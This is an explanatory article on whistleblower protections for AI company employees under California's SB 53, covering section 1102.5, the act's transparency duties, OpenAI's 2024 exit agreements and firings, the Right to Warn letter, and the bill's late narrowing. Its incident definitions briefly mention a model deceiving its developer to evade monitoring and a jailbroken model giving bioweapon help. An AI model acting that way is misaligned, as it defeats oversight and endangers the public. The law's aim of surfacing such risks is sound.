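# Whistleblower protections for AI company employees under California's SB 53

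## What does SB 53 add to California's existing whistleblower law?

SB 53 is a 2025 California law on the most powerful artificial intelligence systems and the companies that build them. Its whistleblower chapter (Labor Code sections 1107 to 1107.2) protects employees at those companies whose jobs concern the technology's gravest dangers. A company may not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish such an employee for reporting that its activities threaten a catastrophe or that it has broken SB 53's safety rules. It also may not use a contract or workplace policy to forbid such reports. The largest companies must run an internal process that lets these employees raise concerns anonymously. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the act on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

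California already had a general whistleblower statute that covers employees in every industry, and SB 53 relies on it for much of its effect. SB 53's transparency chapter gives AI companies new legal duties, and any employee who reports a breach of them can rely on the general statute. The whistleblower chapter also protects a smaller group of employees when they warn about a danger, even if nobody has broken a law.

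### At-will employment

Most jobs in California are "at will". Under section 2922 of the Labor Code, either side can end a job of no fixed term by giving notice, and the employer needs no good reason (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024). Section 2922 by itself offers no remedy to an engineer who is fired for telling a regulator about a dangerous product.

Other laws limit at-will employment by forbidding particular reasons for dismissal. CalChamber's *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, employer guidance from the California Chamber of Commerce, warns that at-will status alone is no defence against most retaliation claims. But a dismissed employee has to find a law that forbids the employer's actual reason, and US protection for people who report wrongdoing is patchy. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a legal research institute's analysis written before SB 53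 passed, explains that no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has instead legislated field by field, with separate protections for railway workers, food-company staff and people who complain about workplace safety. Courts also forbid some dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, but employees can seldom tell in advance how a court would apply that doctrine, so relying on it is risky.

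### Section 1102.5

The most important law for an AI researcher in California is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, whose text FindLaw reproduces. It protects employees who report information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a supervisor, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also protects employees who testify before a public body conducting an inquiry. In each case, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation.

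Several details of the section are fairly well suited to AI companies. It applies whether or not making such reports is part of the employee's job, so a safety tester who writes up problems for a living is still protected. It forbids employers to retaliate preemptively against someone they believe may be about to report. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity and employees whose relatives blew the whistle. However, it leaves employers free to act against people who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, which is a serious limitation in an industry that keeps much of its technical work secret.

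### A danger that breaks no law

All these protections require a violation, or at least reasonable grounds to suspect one. LawAI gives a hypothetical example in which a company's internal tests show that a new model, after a little "jailbreaking" (prompting that gets around its safeguards), will give extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company decides to release the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to warn the government. Unless a statute or regulation forbids the release, the employee has no violation to report, so section 1102.5 does not apply and would not stop the company from firing the employee for the warning.

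The expert panel that Newsom convened on AI policy gave a more everyday example of the same problem. It observed that a company might release a model without following its own safety policy, clearly creating a risk, and still violate no existing law (quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis of SB 53).

In a joint letter printed by the Assembly committee, three industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that existing law already covered whistleblowing about AI safety. They cited section 6310 of the Labor Code, on unsafe working conditions, and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Neither looks like much help to the tester in LawAI's example, because the danger there is to the public rather than the company's staff, and Sarbanes-Oxley chiefly concerns fraud on investors. The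 groups had a stronger argument that a requirement of illegality draws a clear line. Researchers who work on new systems often disagree about what is dangerous, so a law that protects reports of danger leaves employers and employees to guess where a court would set the threshold.

### New duties, and so new violations

SB 53 partly fills the gap by imposing new legal duties on AI companies. Its transparency chapter (sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code) contains four duties that an employee might see a company breach. Some apply to every "frontier developer", roughly a company that trains the very largest models, and others only to a "large frontier developer", which also has high revenue.

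The most important duty for whistleblowing concerns the frontier AI framework, a document that a large frontier developer must publish to explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are, roughly, risks that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must address topics including the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, pre-release review, and security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model), according to the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The company decides how to address these topics, but it must comply with what it has written. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

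This largely addresses the panel's concern about companies that ignore their own policies. If a framework promises a certain test before release and a manager skips the test, the company has violated a state statute. However, the protection is weaker when a framework is full of "may" and "as appropriate", because an employee has much less basis for claiming a violation than under firm commitments.

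The transparency report is a narrower duty. Every frontier developer must publish one when it releases a new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. An employee who knows that the company ran an assessment and left it out of the report can disclose the omission as a violation.

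Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model using deception to evade its developer's monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that an employee with reasonable cause to believe that the company has missed its deadline may report the failure, and in doing so can report the incident too.

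SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. LawAI considers this the first legal protection for employees who correct their companies' claims about safety frameworks, although employees must take the correction to the authorities or to superiors inside the company, not to the press.

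Only large frontier developers face fines under the transparency chapter, but section 1102.5 still protects employees who report a smaller frontier developer's breach. The section covers reports of state statute violations, and a missed incident report is such a violation whatever the company's revenue.

### What the whistleblower chapter adds

Suppose that the company in LawAI's example is a large frontier developer, and that its framework commits it to certain safeguards for any model that can help make biological weapons. If it releases the model without them, it breaks the law, and any employee who learns of this may report it under section 1102.5. The same is true if it falsely tells the public that its tests found nothing alarming. But if the framework leaves the decision to management, and management follows the procedure and tells no lies, releasing the model is not a violation, even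 though the danger is the same.

The whistleblower chapter covers that second situation. A covered employee (someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents) may report that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but does not have to identify a violation. The tester in the example would very likely qualify. A colleague in the sales department who saw the same results probably would not, and would have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires reasonable cause to believe that a law or regulation was violated.

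The chapter also protects covered employees who report a breach of the transparency chapter, though section 1102.5 already provides most of this protection. It adds more to the rules against silencing employees. Section 1102.5 forbids any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents a protected report, and the new chapter explicitly covers contracts as well. Frontier developers must also notify covered employees of their rights, and large ones must provide the anonymous internal channel.

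### Which companies the act binds

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data) using more than 10^26 computing operations. This count includes computing the developer uses to modify the model later, such as by fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The whistleblower chapter does not apply to companies below the computing threshold.

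The act does not create a register of frontier developers, and outsiders often have to estimate how much computing power went into a model. On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. Judging by the companies' own documents, that count was already too low then.

In December 2025, Anthropic described itself as a frontier AI developer and announced that its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve as its framework for SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such plans. The law requires a framework only from large frontier developers, so Anthropic was classifying itself as one. OpenAI did the same with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026),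 which it identifies as its frontier AI framework under the California act.

xAI is the more awkward case. xAI (2025) stated in its framework of 30 December that the document complied with the California act, although LawAI put the company below the revenue line a few weeks later. On its own sales that may have been right: the encyclopedia article *xAI (company)* gives annualized revenue of $100 million in December 2024. But the test adds in affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. The same article lists X Corp., which runs the social network X, as a subsidiary, and SpaceX as xAI's parent since 2026. SpaceX takes in billions of dollars a year. There may be room to argue about whether a parent acquired in 2026 counts towards revenue for 2025, but xAI is very probably a large frontier developer by late 2026.

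At least three companies have published frameworks for the act: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This suggests that they think the act covers them, but it does not prove that they passed its computing threshold, since a cautious company might comply before it had to. The act probably covers other companies too. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff by the AI evaluation group METR, lists Google and "others" alongside these three. However, the list covers the Californian and European rules together, and the European computing threshold is ten times lower, so a company on the list may not be covered in California.

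The legislature seems to have expected this kind of trouble. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions and must consider how easily outsiders can verify that a company meets them.

### The two layers side by side

Covered employees have the protections of both SB 53 and section 1102.5. SB 53's whistleblower chapter expressly leaves section 1102.5 intact, including for employees outside the covered group who report breaches of SB 53. LawAI reads the act this way, as do Kodama and Chen.

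| | All employees: section 1102.5 | Covered employees: whistleblower chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Employers bound | Employers in any industry | Frontier developers |
| What the employee may report | A suspected violation of any statute or regulation, including SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if lawful; or a suspected breach of the transparency chapter |
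| Belief required | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable cause to believe |
| Who may receive the report | Any government or law enforcement agency; a supervisor; an employee with authority to investigate or correct the violation | The state Attorney General; a federal authority; a supervisor; another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the issue |
| Anonymous internal channel | Not required | Required at large frontier developers |

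## Why did California write these protections, and how did the bill change?

Disputes in 2024, most of them at OpenAI, strongly influenced SB 53's whistleblower chapter. Departing OpenAI employees had to choose between valuable equity and the freedom to criticize the company, and one researcher said that OpenAI had fired him over a security warning. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, carried two bills with protections for such employees: SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later. Early drafts of SB 53 covered nearly everyone who worked at an AI company. Lawmakers restricted coverage to employees with safety jobs in the last two weeks of the legislative session, and reporters have not been able to establish who asked for the change.

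### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which in 2024 took the form of units in a holding company. The units vested, or were earned, gradually, but employees who left had to sign a release to keep even their vested units. A redacted departure letter from OpenAI (2024) required the employee to sign within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

The release barred employees from making disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Employees also had to keep the terms of the release secret "now and forever". Apart from disclosures that the law required or protected, they could share the terms only with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and they were liable if any of these people talked. If OpenAI established a breach, it could take back the equity and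 recover its legal fees. Outsiders probably knew so little about the arrangement because the people who had signed the release were not allowed to describe it.

Daniel Kokotajlo did not sign. He had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, where he worked on forecasting, and he resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would develop advanced AI responsibly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, a blog post on the disputes, reproduces a statement in which Kokotajlo wrote that he had told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical. The company accepted his decision, and he expected to lose his vested equity after 60 days.

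On 11 May he disclosed the refusal in a comment on the web forum LessWrong and said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. He still could not say everything he knew, because he was bound by the confidentiality agreement from his first day at OpenAI.

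The news site Vox published an investigation of the exit agreements on 17 May. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* summarizes further documents that Vox then obtained. Altman, the strategy chief Jason Kwon and a former head of personnel had reportedly signed papers containing the clawback provisions, and the chief operating officer had signed the non-disclosure agreement. The company had given some departing employees only a week to decide. Altman's signature makes his explanation harder to accept, though he may not have read or remembered the clause.

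OpenAI said it had never used the power, and on 23 May it told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also said it would drop the language from future exit papers and release former staff from the promise not to criticize it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Kwon apologized for the distress.

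OpenAI never cancelled any units, but a threat to someone's savings can still keep them quiet. Nearly everyone seems to have signed. AIWI cites an estimate from a LessWrong post that more than 500 people may have signed, while only five had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner that spring. He was a researcher on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing an unnamed source, that the company had dismissed him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information.

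Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that Aschenbrenner gave a different account in a podcast interview in June. He said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithms. He showed it to a few colleagues and members of the leadership, who mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The leadership was unhappy that he had gone to the board, and HR gave him a formal warning. He said that when OpenAI fired him months later, it told him the memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning".

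The alleged leak was a document on preparedness, safety and security that Aschenbrenner had shared with some outside researchers. OpenAI reportedly told him that it contained sensitive information and pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner answered that he had removed the sensitive material before sharing the document, that sharing documents this way was normal at the company, and that OpenAI had published a similar timeline. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the interview, OpenAI also accused him of not being forthcoming during its investigation and disliked how he had discussed policy with outsiders.

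OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, though it later denied that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised led to his dismissal. Most of the detail therefore comes from Aschenbrenner, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, even though he finds the leaking charge very weak. The two accounts are closer than they seem, since Aschenbrenner himself says that OpenAI accused him of a leak and then treated the memo as the reason to fire him rather than warn him. Employers often have more than one reason for firing someone, and a law against retaliation has to deal with cases where one reason is legitimate and another is not.

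OpenAI also presented Aschenbrenner with the exit agreement. It fired him shortly before equity worth nearly $1 million would have vested, and offered to let him have the equity if he signed. He refused to sign.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo signed by name, as did Jacob Hilton, Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter.

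The signatories argued that AI companies knew a lot about the dangers of their systems, had only weak duties to tell governments about them, and had financial reasons not to. They said that until governments could oversee the companies properly, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. They also said that confidentiality agreements kept employees quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

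The letter asked companies to commit to four principles. They should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. They should set up a verifiably anonymous process for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. They should support a culture of open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets. They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

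Saunders, who had left OpenAI in February, told Business Insider that Aschenbrenner's dismissal and the non-disclosure agreements had led to the four principles (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC calling for action*, 2024). Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers, and had signed partly to make clear that the appeal was not only about OpenAI.

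The demand about confidential information drew the sharpest criticism. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that some whistleblower protection made sense but thought the letter was a serious mistake. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces, Achiam argued that the demand would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgment, and that some of those secrets could be dangerous. He also feared it would threaten an informal understanding inside the labs that staff could talk openly about catastrophic risk as long as they never shared confidential material.

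Achiam's phrase "carte blanche" overstates what the signatories asked for, since they accepted that employees should use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. But they wanted employees to stay free to go public until then, and no company had a process that met their description, so in the short term their demand differed little in practice from Achiam's reading. Mowshowitz, who was much more sympathetic to the letter, also doubted that letting employees go public in the meantime was a good idea.

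OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held responded that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also pointed to a hotline, open since April, for employees to raise concerns anonymously.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July, news broke that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had reported OpenAI's agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. Their lawyer said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (2024) that his firm had filed a formal complaint and then sent a letter to the SEC's chairman on 1 July. He called the agreements clear violations of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that protects people who report to the SEC, and possible violations of federal obstruction law.

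KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from Kohn's firm, lists four alleged violations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep agreements confidential even when the agreements themselves violated securities law.
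- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure clause and to fine the company for each improper agreement. They also asked the SEC to make OpenAI correct its culture of secrecy and tell past and present staff of their right to report.

OpenAI's 2024 release partly supports these charges, though the complaint may have rested on other agreements as well. One paragraph required employees to get written consent from the chief operating officer before disclosing proprietary information, and made no exception for regulators. Another required them to give up any money a government agency might win on their behalf, but it also preserved their right to file charges with state and federal agencies and give them information. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had never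 blocked reports to the government. A worried employee without a lawyer might still have read the consent requirement and kept quiet, which is why the SEC's rules also cover agreements that only discourage reporting.

The SEC would not tell Business Insider whether a complaint existed. The agency has not announced any action against OpenAI over it, and AIWI's case study found none.

Five senators also wrote to Altman in July, asking how OpenAI would meet its public safety commitments and whether it would stop penalizing employees who raised concerns. The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had given the whistleblowers' letter to the press, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI for its revised agreements, the number of employees who had requested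 permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. His staff had already asked the company for records twice. A spokeswoman for Grassley said that OpenAI had not yet provided the agreements, according to *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a Washington Post story republished by the Press Herald.

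The dispute about the dangers of AI ended up before a securities regulator because no law specifically covered safety warnings from AI companies, but securities law did forbid some of the contract terms that troubled the employees.

### What OpenAI changed

An OpenAI spokeswoman responded to Grassley's letter by saying that the company's policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency, according to the same Washington Post story. On the day of the letter, Altman wrote that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms in May, along with the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, and that it had never used those provisions. The exception for mutual agreements remained, and Kwon repeated it in his reply to the five senators, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024).

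OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), published in October 2024, prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, even if it turns out to be unsubstantiated, and leaves staff free to report to the SEC and other agencies. OpenAI (2026) announced a revised version on 12 January 2026, less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect. The revised version lists the California Attorney General's office among the agencies that employees may contact. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some matters may reach the board's audit committee. Employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

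These changes met some of the demands of the letter's signatories. Former employees could criticize OpenAI without risking their equity, and staff had an anonymous hotline. But the hotline led to OpenAI's own departments, and the signatories had asked for a route to regulators and to an independent organization as well. AIWI also questions whether the policy's promise not to retaliate is legally binding. If it is not, OpenAI can withdraw it. OpenAI's reversal also left other companies free to write the same clauses into their contracts.

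Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded and which makes the Claude models, had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. After public discussion in July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce them in earlier agreements. Anthropic acted faster and with less fuss than OpenAI, but its employees also had to rely on their company's goodwill.

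### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener was meanwhile trying to pass SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety protocols and held them responsible for some of the harm their models caused. Its whistleblower section would have protected employees who told the California Attorney General that a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", a term that covered mass casualties and very costly attacks. Employees would not have needed to show that the company had broken a law.

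According to the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated SB 53's whistleblower provisions in late 2025, SB 1047 would have protected virtually all workers who came into contact with AI development, including contractors, advisers and board members.

OpenAI opposed the bill. On 22 August 2024, two of its former employees responded with a public letter to Newsom and the leaders of the legislature, saying they were "disappointed but not surprised" (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024, *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*). They described the exit agreements and alleged that the company had deployed GPT-4 early in India in violation of its own safety procedures and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They argued that employees would be the first to know if an AI developer did something seriously unsafe, and that the federal efforts and proposals OpenAI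 preferred did nothing to protect whistleblowers.

They also praised the bill for protecting only disclosures to government officials, which they thought struck a careful balance with companies' intellectual property. Less than three months earlier, both men had signed the Right to Warn letter, demanding that companies tolerate some public disclosures of confidential information. They supported SB 1047 even though it did not protect such disclosures. This demand, the letter's most controversial, had dropped out of the legislative debate, and SB 53 did not include it either.

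Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then concluded that the amended bill was probably beneficial on balance. Saunders and Kokotajlo disagreed with some of the changes but preferred Anthropic's approach to that of OpenAI, which they accused of fearmongering about AI developers leaving California.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to the Public Press, 165 industry opponents had lobbied against it. He publicly objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. At the same time, he asked leading AI experts to advise the state on how to regulate the most powerful models.

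### The working group and the drafts of SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 without waiting for the experts. The early bill consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. It left out the wider safety duties that had made SB 1047 contentious. Protecting employees from retaliation was presumably easier for legislators to support than regulating the models themselves.

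In its June 2025 report, the working group credited insiders with "surfacing misconduct, identifying systemic risks, and fostering accountability". According to the Public Press, which quotes this passage, the group recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties because wide coverage would make companies more accountable. AIWI notes that the report refers to the Right to Warn signatories' demands, which makes the report the clearest link between the disputes of 2024 and the act.

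In July, Wiener expanded SB 53 into a transparency bill by adding duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. These duties became the transparency chapter. Politico reported that month that, after the experts' report appeared, he had written to several AI companies asking for suggestions to improve the bill.

The early drafts followed experts' advice on whom to protect. Any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could qualify. Including contractors mattered because they often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the Public Press. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents tech whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns for transparency and oversight, supported an early draft. Encode, a youth-led AI policy organization, co-sponsored the bill.

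The Public Press obtained an archive of letters to legislative committees and found that opponents had strongly objected to the early whistleblower provisions. The objectors included the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which argued in a joint letter that existing law was enough.

### The amendments of September 2025

Between 2 and 5 September, amendments replaced dozens of lines of the bill. The most important change for whistleblowers removed contractors, board members and most employees from the new protections, leaving only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The amendments also narrowed what people could report, and excluded harm from lawful activity of the federal government. The Public Press connects that exclusion to the Defense Department's July announcement of partnerships with Anthropic,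 Google, OpenAI and xAI, but cites no evidence that one led to the other.

Other parts of the bill became weaker over the same months. The act Newsom signed caps fines at $1 million, while an earlier version allowed $10 million for catastrophic incidents. It also lets companies redact trade secrets from their safety reports, requires them to report stolen model code only if someone is physically harmed, and no longer mentions outside audits.

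One change broadened the protections. In an early draft, a risk qualified only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, but the final act lowered that threshold to more than 50. This helps covered employees who warn of smaller disasters, but not the people whom the amendments removed from coverage.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Earlier drafts of SB 53 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
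| Who was protected | Employees, contractors, advisers and board members | Employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Casualty threshold | "Mass casualties", with no fixed number | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries in an early draft | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
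| What they could report | An unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if lawful | A catastrophic risk from the company's activities, in broader terms than the final text | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if lawful; or a breach of the transparency chapter |
| Penalties and remedies | Action against companies that misled the public, if harm or an imminent threat followed | Fines of up to $10 million for catastrophic incidents | Fines of up to $1 million for breaches of the transparency chapter; for employees, court orders and a burden of proof that can shift to the employer |

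The best public defense of the narrowing came from Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. He told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about insiders who might reveal proprietary information. He argued that if too many people had these protections, far more might use them unfairly against their employers. Encode wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the companies' wish to guard trade secrets and avoid being "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers".

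The trade-secret part of this argument is not very convincing. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 protected anyone who took secrets to a journalist, and a confidential report to the Attorney General is very different from publication. The concern about how many people would be protected is stronger. Each additional protected person might claim, after an ordinary dismissal, that they were fired for giving a safety warning, and defending such claims costs money even when the employer wins. A legislature could reasonably want to limit that cost, but it could also have done so by tightening the standard of proof or narrowing the kind of danger that counts, instead of excluding people by job.

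Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network called the narrower scope "concerning" and argued that the widest definition of a whistleblower always best protects both whistleblowers and the people the technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that the protections had been narrowed to certain people in certain parts of a company, and to certain kinds of catastrophic threat. Freelancers seem to have lost the most. Section 1102.5 still covers employees outside the safety teams, but independent contractors at AI companies generally aren't covered by either that section or SB 53.

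### Wiener's answers and the missing records

When the Public Press asked Wiener about the amendments just after the bill passed, he said he could not recall details from the rush at the end of the session. The newspaper later asked by email which people and organizations had been involved, and a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." Three of Wiener's senior staff members did not respond to repeated emails about who had made the changes and why.

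At a press event on 10 November, a reporter asked Wiener whether the law protected employees who raised a safety concern before any harm had occurred. "I think it would be before or after," he answered, adding that before was obviously better. The Public Press took this as a sign that he was unfamiliar with his own bill. It reads the act as protecting reports about only four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require that someone has already died or been injured. Rosenberg said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove in advance how much damage a risk would cause.

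Wiener was hesitant, but his reading was closer to the text than his critics' was. The list of critical safety incidents helps define which employees the chapter covers and which events a company must report to the state, but it does not define what an employee may report. A covered employee may warn of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, and needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. The newspaper is right that the threshold is high and right about how many people the final definition leaves out, but its comparison table wrongly marks SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs.

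The newspaper also requested legislative records that might show who had influenced the text. The Senate Rules Committee released the archive of letters to other committees but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. It cited an exemption that allows, but does not require, the legislature to withhold those communications.

The newspaper established that companies and trade groups had access to Wiener's office. His staff acknowledged that, before his colleagues voted, he had held discussions with TechNet, one of the trade groups that signed the joint letter. His spokesman said that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance" and later supported the bill publicly. Together with Gandhi's account of pressure from AI companies, this evidence makes it likely that the industry influenced the narrowing. It does not show who proposed the wording about safety jobs, and "technical assistance"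 could mean anything from correcting a definition to drafting a clause.

Wiener has defended the result as a "light touch" law that balances public safety against innovation. He told the Public Press that it was the first law he knew of to protect reports about safety practices that might not break any law, but the newspaper reported that aviation, rail and motor vehicle workers already had such protection. At the November event, he said he had no plans to update the act.

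## Which employees are protected?

The whistleblower chapter protects "covered employees", which section 1107(b) of the Labor Code defines as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition plainly covers someone whose job is testing models for catastrophic risks but not someone who runs the payroll. Many people at an AI company fall somewhere in between. LawAI considers the boundary an open question that a court may have to settle. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labor law blog OnLabor, also finds it unclear who qualifies.

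### The wording of the definition

The chapter does not define "employee", and courts have had trouble with the same word in section 1102.5. In *Brown v. City of Inglewood*, the California Supreme Court considered whether an elected city treasurer could sue under that section after she accused the mayor of overpaying a contractor. Jenkins (2025), writing for the court, found the text inconclusive, turned to legislative history and related statutes, and decided that she could not. A court that read SB 53 the same way would very probably hold that contractors and board members are not employees, because the legislature deleted both groups from the bill just before passing it. Executives have a better claim, since "employee" in corporation law includes an officer but not a director, according to a law dictionary that Jenkins quotes.

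SB 53 covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, so coverage depends on a person's duties. Section 1102.5, by contrast, protects a report whether or not making it is part of the employee's job. SB 53 mentions no job titles and does not require safety to be the person's main duty. Any one of the three kinds of work is enough, so an engineer who builds safeguards one day a week can argue that this is "addressing" risk. It is less clear whether the company must have assigned the responsibility or whether doing the work in practice is enough.

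Critical safety incidents are of four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and harm results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

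The definition refers to the *risk* of these incidents, so none of them has to have happened.

The version of this list in the Labor Code's whistleblower chapter is wider than the one in the transparency chapter, according to the full text in AGORA. A theft of weights counts under the transparency chapter only if it leads to death or bodily injury, while damage to or loss of property is enough under the whistleblower chapter. The whistleblower chapter also refers to foundation models in general, not just those above the computing threshold. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore qualify through work on one of its smaller models.

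### A broad and a narrow reading

Read broadly, the definition could cover a large share of the staff. LawAI gives the example of information security, where anyone who protects the company's data is in some sense responsible for addressing the risk of unauthorized access to model weights. Courts must also construe the act "liberally" to achieve its purposes, and its findings describe whistleblower protections as "key instruments to increase transparency". If the definition is ambiguous, these provisions favor the reading that protects more people.

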